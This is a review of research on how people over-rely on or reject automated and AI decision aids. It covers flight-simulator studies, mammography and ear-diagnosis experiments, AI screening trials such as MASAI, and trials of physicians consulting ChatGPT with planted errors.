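# Trust in automated and AI decision support in healthcare, emergencies and the military

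## Trust, reliance and the two ways they go wrong

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a classification or an alert but leaves the decision to them. Some aids apply fixed rules, like a hospital program that raises an alarm when a patient's pulse and temperature cross set limits. Others use AI models trained on past cases, like software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Ambulance services use decision aids to identify callers describing a cardiac arrest, and air-defence crews use them to tell an incoming missile from a friendly aircraft.

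People who work with such aids make two opposite mistakes, following the aid when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Following wrong advice is automation bias when the person relies on the aid more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking. Rejecting right advice is algorithm aversion when the person knows, or could know, that the aid does better than the alternative. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research, from which it spread to the study of medical software. Algorithm aversion got its name later, from experiments in which people stopped using a statistical forecaster after seeing it make mistakes.

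### Attitude and behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the aid recommends. They argue that trust guides reliance, particularly where a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. But trust does not fully determine reliance, and a person can have one without the other.

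Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a study in which airline pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine in response to the false message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

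Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise an experiment in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice from an AI as lower in quality than advice from a human, but relied on it anyway. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe an experiment in which participants' trust ratings fell after the AI made visible errors, but their reliance fell by less. This is one experiment in a review of only six studies, so it is more an illustration than a general rule. People can also trust an aid without acting on it. For example, a nurse may think well of an alert system but leave an alert unanswered because another patient needs her. A survey of how much people trust an aid is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

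### Four outcomes and how to count them

Advice is right or wrong, and a person follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes, with a letter for the number of cases in each:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | a: correct reliance | b: under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | c: over-reliance | d: correct rejection |

The over-reliance rate is c / (c + d), the share of wrong advice that people follow. The under-reliance rate is b / (a + b), the share of right advice that they reject. The table also covers cases where an aid raises no alert, if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

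Neither rate proves a bias by itself. Someone who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, which is why the better experiments include a group without the aid. Following wrong advice can also be part of the best policy. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, a person working alone is right in 70, and the person cannot tell which ten pieces of advice are wrong. The person does best by following the aid every time, which yields 90 correct decisions and an over-reliance rate of 100%, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

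Studies also calculate the rate of following wrong advice from different totals. Suppose an aid is wrong in ten of 100 cases and the person follows it in six of those ten. One researcher might report that people follow 60% of wrong advice, and another that wrong advice leads to a wrong decision in 6% of cases, though both are describing the same behaviour. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), the most cited review in the field, is a source of two figures that readers easily confuse. It covers 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), its meta-analysis found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This increase is relative to the risk without the software, so if unaided clinicians get 20 cases in 100 wrong, clinicians given bad advice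 would get about 25 wrong. The other figure appears in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article on patient safety, which reports that clinicians gave up their own correct decision for erroneous advice 6% to 11% of the time. This figure covers only changes from a right decision to a wrong one, so it is not directly comparable with the 26%.

Romeo and Conti found three further measures in more recent experiments on AI. The most common is agreement with incorrect recommendations. Some researchers use the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes a first answer after seeing the advice. Others use the weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates. It is the distance a person's answer moves divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who first says 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A high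 switching rate or weight of advice is good if the advice was right and bad if it was wrong, so neither measure is informative until the researcher separates correct from incorrect advice.

### The flight-simulator experiment

The experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) did the most to separate two ways of relying too much on automation. People make commission errors when they act on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors when they fail to act because the aid raised no alert. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details the design and the numbers.

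Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes in a computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone, and there were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid in a corner of the screen that announced each event and recommended the response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid then missed six events and gave wrong directions six times.

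Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the students could have checked the aid against gauges that were always right. The unaided group's results rule out simple inattention as the explanation.

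Retellings of this experiment tend to leave out that participants did better overall with the aid. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the unaided participants outperformed the others, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, they report 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without. The aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. If those rates stayed fixed, the aid would have stopped improving the overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. People can thus show automation bias and still perform better with an aid than without one, and Goddard and colleagues likewise note that most research on clinical decision support finds better performance overall. How harmful over-reliance is depends on how serious the consequences are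 when the aid fails, and in the simulator every event counted the same.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they over-relied on it even though they underrated it. Following wrong directives correlated most strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. It is unclear whether the students who thought worst of the aid followed it less. The table of correlations indicates that they did, but the commentary next to it describes the opposite result.

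### Calibration, attention and checking

Lee and See call the two failures misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, where they reject its capabilities. Their remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the aid is right. More trust therefore helps only up to the level that the aid's accuracy justifies, so designers should not simply try to increase it.

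Calibration of this general kind is not enough to protect a person from the aid's errors. A student in the simulator who correctly believes that the aid is right 94% of the time might therefore never check the gauges. She would then follow every wrong directive, because she can catch the errors only by checking.

Attention is central to how Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They define complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system. It arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The joystick task in the simulator fits this description well. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They trace automation bias partly to the same attentional processes,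 which would explain why omission and commission errors occur together.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, mostly supports this. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did ordering students to verify every directive or printing "Verify" next to each one. Explaining commission and omission errors to the students helped somewhat. Those students followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everybody else. Training may therefore reduce commission errors without preventing them, while omission errors are harder to reduce because a missing alert gives people no cue to start checking.

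Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so competition between tasks cannot fully explain it. In an earlier review that Romeo and Conti draw on, Lyell and Coiera (2017) point mainly to how hard the advice is to verify. They argue that the more mental effort a check takes, the more likely people are to skip it.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on AI systems from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare and five in defence. In their view, professional experience and knowledge of the subject protect people best against mistakes, though experts still make them. Explanations of the AI's reasoning make users more willing to accept a system, but often do not help them notice when it is wrong. Telling people that they are responsible for the result does not make them check more either.

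Making people do some of the work themselves has a better record. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong recommendations than participants who simply got explanations, but they liked the system less. However, clinicians who judge a case before the AI does sometimes stick to their judgement when the AI disagrees, so a measure meant to reduce over-reliance can cause under-reliance.

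Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers, accepted advice that fitted what they already thought and doubted the rest. This is confirmation bias, and it can lead the same person both to accept bad advice and to reject good advice. Romeo and Conti suggest that these studies overlook people who express reluctance and comply anyway. This is a fair point, but it does not invalidate the three results. They also conclude that risk has no significant effect on automation bias, but the evidence for this is thin. It consists of a defence simulation with 40 participants and the observation that consumers also over-rely on algorithms for trivial choices. Because the review included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, it cannot show which of the two mistakes is more common.

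### Why good detectors give mostly false alerts

The discussion so far has assumed that the aid's advice is usually right. But even a good aid that watches for rare events often gives more false alarms than true ones, because it has far more chances to give a false one.

Sensitivity is the share of real events for which the aid raises an alert. Specificity is the share of non-events for which it correctly stays silent. The base rate is how often the event occurs among all cases. From these three comes the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true:

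positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose an aid with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% is used on 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have the condition. It flags 90 of the 100 patients who are ill, and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 who are well, which is 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 8%. If the condition were ten times as common, half of the aid's alerts would be true. The cardiac arrest alerts that dispatchers in Copenhagen received are a real example of this effect.

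Any single alert from such an aid is probably false, so a clinician who dismisses most of them is not showing algorithm aversion. Responding to every alert is still worthwhile if missing an ill patient does more than eleven times the harm of a needless check. Staff who receive hundreds of alerts may stop weighing these harms and respond less and less, which is known as alert fatigue. Clinicians do have good reason to trust the absence of an alert. Only ten of the 8,920 patients the aid does not flag are ill, about one in 900, and a busy clinician has little reason to look for them. The same aid can therefore lead people to ignore its alerts and to rely on it to flag every ill patient.

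### Four questions for every case

*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) reports that earlier studies had not examined differences in trust between domains within a single study. Most comparisons, such as those of doctors with dispatchers or soldiers, are therefore between experiments that differ in much besides the domain, so they don't directly show the domain's effect. Four questions help to identify those other differences.

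Whether a 90%-accurate detector is worth obeying depends on how much harm its errors do and to whom. A false sepsis alert takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a false hostile label on a radar screen can lead to the deaths of the people in the aircraft.

People can match their trust in an aid to its accuracy only if they get outcome feedback, meaning they learn after a decision whether they and the aid were right. Someone who waits years for this feedback, or never gets it, has no way to calibrate their trust in the meantime.

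Whether people should follow an aid depends partly on whether they can check its advice in time. The students in the simulator could, because their gauges were always right and they had ten seconds before a reading reset itself. For people who lack either reliable gauges or the time to read them, following the aid may be the best option.

Frequent errors put people off using an aid, sometimes rightly. Very rare errors are also dangerous, according to Romeo and Conti, who draw on the earlier reviews, because users trust a more accurate aid more and check it less closely when it does fail.

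## Radiologists reading scans with AI suggestions

Radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, but there are too few radiologists to do this. Some decision aids for this work suggest a diagnosis or category, while others score each mammogram for risk and mark suspicious areas.

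### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast images, and doctors use it to decide what to do next. Its main categories run from 1 (normal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

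The table combines the accuracy figures with the details of the three groups in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Experience | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
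| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, a radiologist with five months' practice did about as well as one with a decade's. Experience made a difference only when the AI was wrong, and even then the very experienced group got fewer than half of the images right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that leads to needless tests rather than a missed cancer. Their average bias score was 4.0, against 1.2 for the very experienced.

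The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the AI. If a radiologist initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after n correct suggestions in a row, the probability that the next one is correct is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 11/12, or 92%, after ten. The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy close to this, at a median of nine out of ten, and their own skill at a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Anyone who believes those ratings should defer to the AI. But it was right for only 70% of the next 40 mammograms, so the radiologists had based their trust on an unrepresentative sample.

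The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but weaker evidence of how much. Nobody read the mammograms without the AI, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. That is one reason not to compare these figures with the 26% increase in risk that Goddard and colleagues calculated for clinical software. Some wrong ratings also differed from the AI's, so the inexperienced group followed at most 80% of the wrong suggestions. The very experienced group had only five members.

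*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction, because frequent errors cause more wrong readings but, as Romeo and Conti note, users check a more accurate aid less closely. The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some apparent automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

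Inexperienced radiologists also made the opposite mistake, giving a wrong category to about 20% of the mammograms that the AI had categorised correctly. If that rate holds for the 28 correct suggestions in the second set of 40 mammograms, they got about 62% of the set right, compared with the 70% they would have got right by copying the AI every time.

### Too little weight on good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) studied this kind of under-reliance. Professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions, and the researchers compared how far the radiologists changed their assessments with how far they should have changed them according to probability theory. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, so the predictions did not reliably improve their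 diagnoses. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

They also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen. Suppose a radiologist thinks a shadow has an 80% chance of being disease (odds of 4 to 1), and the AI also gives 80%. If these were independent evidence, and disease had been as likely as not beforehand, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds little, and the right answer is still close to 80%. A radiologist can therefore be too confident when the AI agrees and too dismissive when it disagrees.

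In a Swedish experiment on ear infections, the same people made both errors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. The participants diagnosed all 21 alone, and then again in a different order with probabilities from a fictitious AI. The AI favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and the wrong one for three.

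Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but participants would have reached 86% by copying the AI. In 1,530 cases, the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the participant ended with the right answer in 784 (51%) of them. In another 322 cases, the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and the participant ended with a wrong answer in 174 (54%). So when the AI contradicted them, participants were about as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Some of these changes were probably just inconsistency, because participants also dropped a correct first answer 9% of the time when the AI agreed with it.

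One profession can both follow bad advice and reject good advice if its members follow a fixed share of the advice that contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong. If that share is half, they will follow half of the bad advice and reject half of the good. If they trust the AI more, they will reject less good advice but follow more bad advice. To reduce both mistakes, they need to be better at telling good advice from bad. In the ear study, under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. Participants missed 746 chances to correct a wrong answer and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 174 times. The difference arose mostly because the AI was right six times as often as it was wrong.

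The mistakes an experiment can find also depend on the advice researchers choose to give. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency physicians checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the AI was right about every image. In 339 cases, physicians first missed a subtle collapse. After seeing the AI's alert, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%). The other 38% is an upper limit on under-reliance, because some physicians may have accepted the diagnosis without wanting a scan. The experiment could not have detected over-reliance, because the AI was never wrong.

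### Does experience protect?

The mammography experiment suggests that experience offers partial protection, and an experiment on brain scans found a stronger effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with an AI and once without. Among the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

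Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. For each of three examinations, participants saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, then its verdict. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool. After seeing its verdict, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, both groups' accuracy rose by about the same amount.

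The radiographers resisted bad advice better than the students did without losing the benefit of good advice, which seems like ideal protection. But the figures for wrong advice after the verdict come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

Trust in the AI fell in both groups, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Neither group was told the correct diagnoses, so participants may have judged the AI by how often it agreed with them. That would be a reasonable test for an expert, but a poor one for a student whose own answers are often wrong.

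The ear study has larger groups and a less favourable result. These are the participants' accuracy rates with and without the AI.

| Clinical experience | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 69% | 83% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 64% | 81% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 67% | 83% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 71% | 87% |

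Hedman and colleagues conclude that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. They base this on a ratio that compares errors with and without the AI, but their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with it. On the three images where the AI was wrong, the most experienced group's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. That group had more correct answers to begin with and lost about a third of them, while the students lost about half of theirs, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

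The results may differ because experience helps when it makes the advice easy to check. The false alarms in the aneurysm study included normal variations in the shape of an artery, which an expert may recognise at once. The three misleading eardrum cases were hard for everybody, and even the most experienced physicians got only 56% of them right on their own. Experience is less useful against a wrong suggestion when the expert is already unsure. This would fit Lyell and Coiera's view that people rely too much on advice when it is difficult to verify.

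### Results from screening programmes

The most important trial in real screening is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

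Radiologists can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so a better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result does so, but it does not establish a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

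MASAI is therefore strong evidence that this way of using AI works at least as well as two radiologists, with much less reading. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, points out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. That may be right, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it is still unknown whether this use of AI saves lives.

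The results also show little about reliance, because they combine the work of the AI and the radiologists, and the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist may have ignored a correct mark, or missed a cancer because the AI gave it a low score, and the totals would not show either. AI-supported screening still missed about a fifth of the cancers, some of which a radiologist might have noticed without the AI. As in the flight simulator, overall results can improve even if people rely too much on the aid when it fails.

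In a small eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts, a comparison missing from the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. Failing to report a cancer because the AI did not flag it is an omission error. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study cannot show how many cancers readers would miss in a real programme.

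One way to limit the problem is to hide the AI's opinion until the radiologists have formed their own. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this with 15,356 women in Germany. The manufacturer says the software has the same algorithm as the version in MASAI. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's score. Radiologists who could see the score then met to discuss every case that a reader or the AI had flagged. The AI found ten cancers that both readers had missed, which increased the number detected by 9.5%, but using it meant recalling 149 more women for further tests.

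Blind first readings resemble the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Dratsch suggests other safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, including showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for blind first readings is better than the evidence for accountability, which did not make people check more in the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed. But blind readings lose much of the reduction in workload that AI offers. In MASAI, most of that reduction came from having only one radiologist read most of the mammograms.

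### Costs, errors and late feedback

A false alarm in screening can mean weeks of anxiety and an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer may grow until it is harder to treat. The harm from a miss depends on the type of cancer. In the German study, all nine of the invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

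The AI in that study flagged 1,223 women, of whom 102 had cancer, so its positive predictive value was about 8%. The conference dismissed 799 of the flags. Nobody can be sure that every dismissal was right, because the researchers counted women as healthy if the conference recommended no further tests. Among the 14,133 women the AI did not flag, there were 13 known cancers, or about one in 1,100.

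Radiologists get much better feedback on false alarms than on missed cancers. When they recall a woman, further tests soon show whether she has cancer, so they keep learning about the AI's false alarms. A cancer that both the radiologist and the AI miss may surface only months or years later, and the radiologist may never hear about it. At MASAI's rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight such cases a year to learn from, even if they heard about every one.

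AI is also worst at finding these late cancers. In Norwegian data from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newest version of one system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists who judge the AI by the cancers they already know about will therefore trust a low score too much.

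The time radiologists need to check the AI's advice depends on what the advice is. They can look at an area the AI has marked in seconds, although they may need more images or a biopsy to be sure what it is. To check a low score, they have to read the whole mammogram as carefully as they would without the AI. Screening is not an emergency, so they could take the time, but that would remove part of the reason for using AI.

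Checking also takes skill, and radiologists might lose some of it if they always have help. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in four Polish centres. The 19 experienced endoscopists in it found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided procedures before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so different patients or seasonal changes could also explain the drop.

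## Physicians consulting chatbots for a diagnosis

Given a description of a patient, a chatbot such as ChatGPT can list possible diagnoses, set out the findings for and against each one and suggest which tests to order, whereas the software in the radiology experiments produced a category, a probability or a mark on an image. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate new text. Physicians usually choose whether to consult it.

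### What access to a chatbot changed

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their leading diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had ChatGPT then scored the answers.

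The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers put the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

That gap suggests under-reliance, but other explanations are possible. The researchers had carefully refined their prompt, while nine of the 25 physicians in the ChatGPT group had used it at most once before, so some may never have got answers as good as the researchers did. The scoring also rewarded complete written reasoning, which a language model can produce in seconds, much faster than a physician.

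Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took more time. In the other, AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone in either trial.

The largest gain was in a study in Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with GPT-4o, a later model, averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to a statement from the Lahore University of Management Sciences. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to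 have missed. Copying every GPT-4o answer would therefore have raised the physicians' average score but lowered their scores on some cases.

All 58 physicians in that trial had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, so the trial cannot show what the training contributed, although the researchers present the result as evidence for such training. The physicians without AI also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which may have left more room for improvement.

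### Planted errors

None of these trials controlled when the chatbot was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial that did, which ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions and conventional resources if they wished.

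The researchers inserted errors into three of the six suggestions given to 22 of the physicians, while the other 22 received suggestions without planted errors. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but serious, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

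| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the loss on the flawed cases, because three of the second group's six suggestions were correct. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with correct suggestions, the loss on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis.

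Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors harmed performance by inducing automation bias. That is the most likely explanation for much of the loss, but the 14-point difference does not measure automation bias alone. The trial had no group without suggestions, and a physician who ignored a flawed suggestion would still lack the correct one that the other group received, and might score lower for that reason alone. Under the same assumption as before, the unadjusted averages imply a score of about 62% on the flawed cases, well above the 42.6% that physicians without AI scored in the earlier trial. The cases and scoring may have differed, so this comparison does not show that flawed suggestions helped anyone.

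The loss occurred even though physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group did so. Those who did not could hardly have been misled by it, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger than the average. The similar rates also suggest that the planted errors did not deter many physicians from using it. Making an aid optional does not help physicians know when to ignore it.

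Twenty hours of training, part of it on this problem, did not make the physicians immune either. The training may still have reduced the harm, just as explaining the two kinds of error to students in the flight simulator reduced commission errors without eliminating them. Only a comparison with untrained physicians could show whether the training helped.

The planted errors were also far more frequent than a useful chatbot's errors should be. If one suggestion in ten were flawed and each flawed suggestion lowered the score by 28 points, the average score would fall by less than 3 points. But each error could reduce the score by more than 28 points, because people check a more accurate aid less closely.

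### A traffic light for each suggestion

The same researchers then tested a remedy in another trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the suggestions. One group of physicians saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

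The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, although the true effect could be quite small. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It also had no group with error-free suggestions, so it is unclear how much of the harm from the errors the cues prevented.

Lahore University of Management Sciences described the planned traffic light in a registry entry before enrolment began. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and the average determines the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard test questions, green if it is 100%, and orange if it is in between. GPT-5.1 also generates the suggestions, so only two of the three ratings come from other models.

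Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, so the light is red. But ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% average about 87%, so the light is orange. Averaging can therefore hide the low rating that the physician most needs to see.

When the traffic light is wrong, a physician may reject a correct suggestion marked red or fail to check a flawed one marked green. The 7.6 points are an average over all the cases, so they do not measure how physicians respond to either mistake. The light is itself a decision aid, and physicians can over-rely on it too.

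The traffic light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. The researchers wrote the errors into the suggestions, so the three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and all three might then rate a wrong suggestion highly. Testing the traffic light on ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious this problem is.

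### Do fluent explanations hide errors?

NEJM Clinician uses the term "fluency trap" for the danger that a confident, well-written explanation will make a wrong diagnosis harder to notice than if the diagnosis were given alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* collects warnings on the subject from opinion papers and surveys.

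The trials with planted errors do not test the idea either, because every physician who consulted ChatGPT got fluent text. A direct test would present the same wrong diagnosis to some physicians on its own and to others with a polished explanation. The explanation might make the diagnosis more persuasive, but it would also give physicians more to check. If it mentioned a symptom the patient does not have, for example, they would have a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

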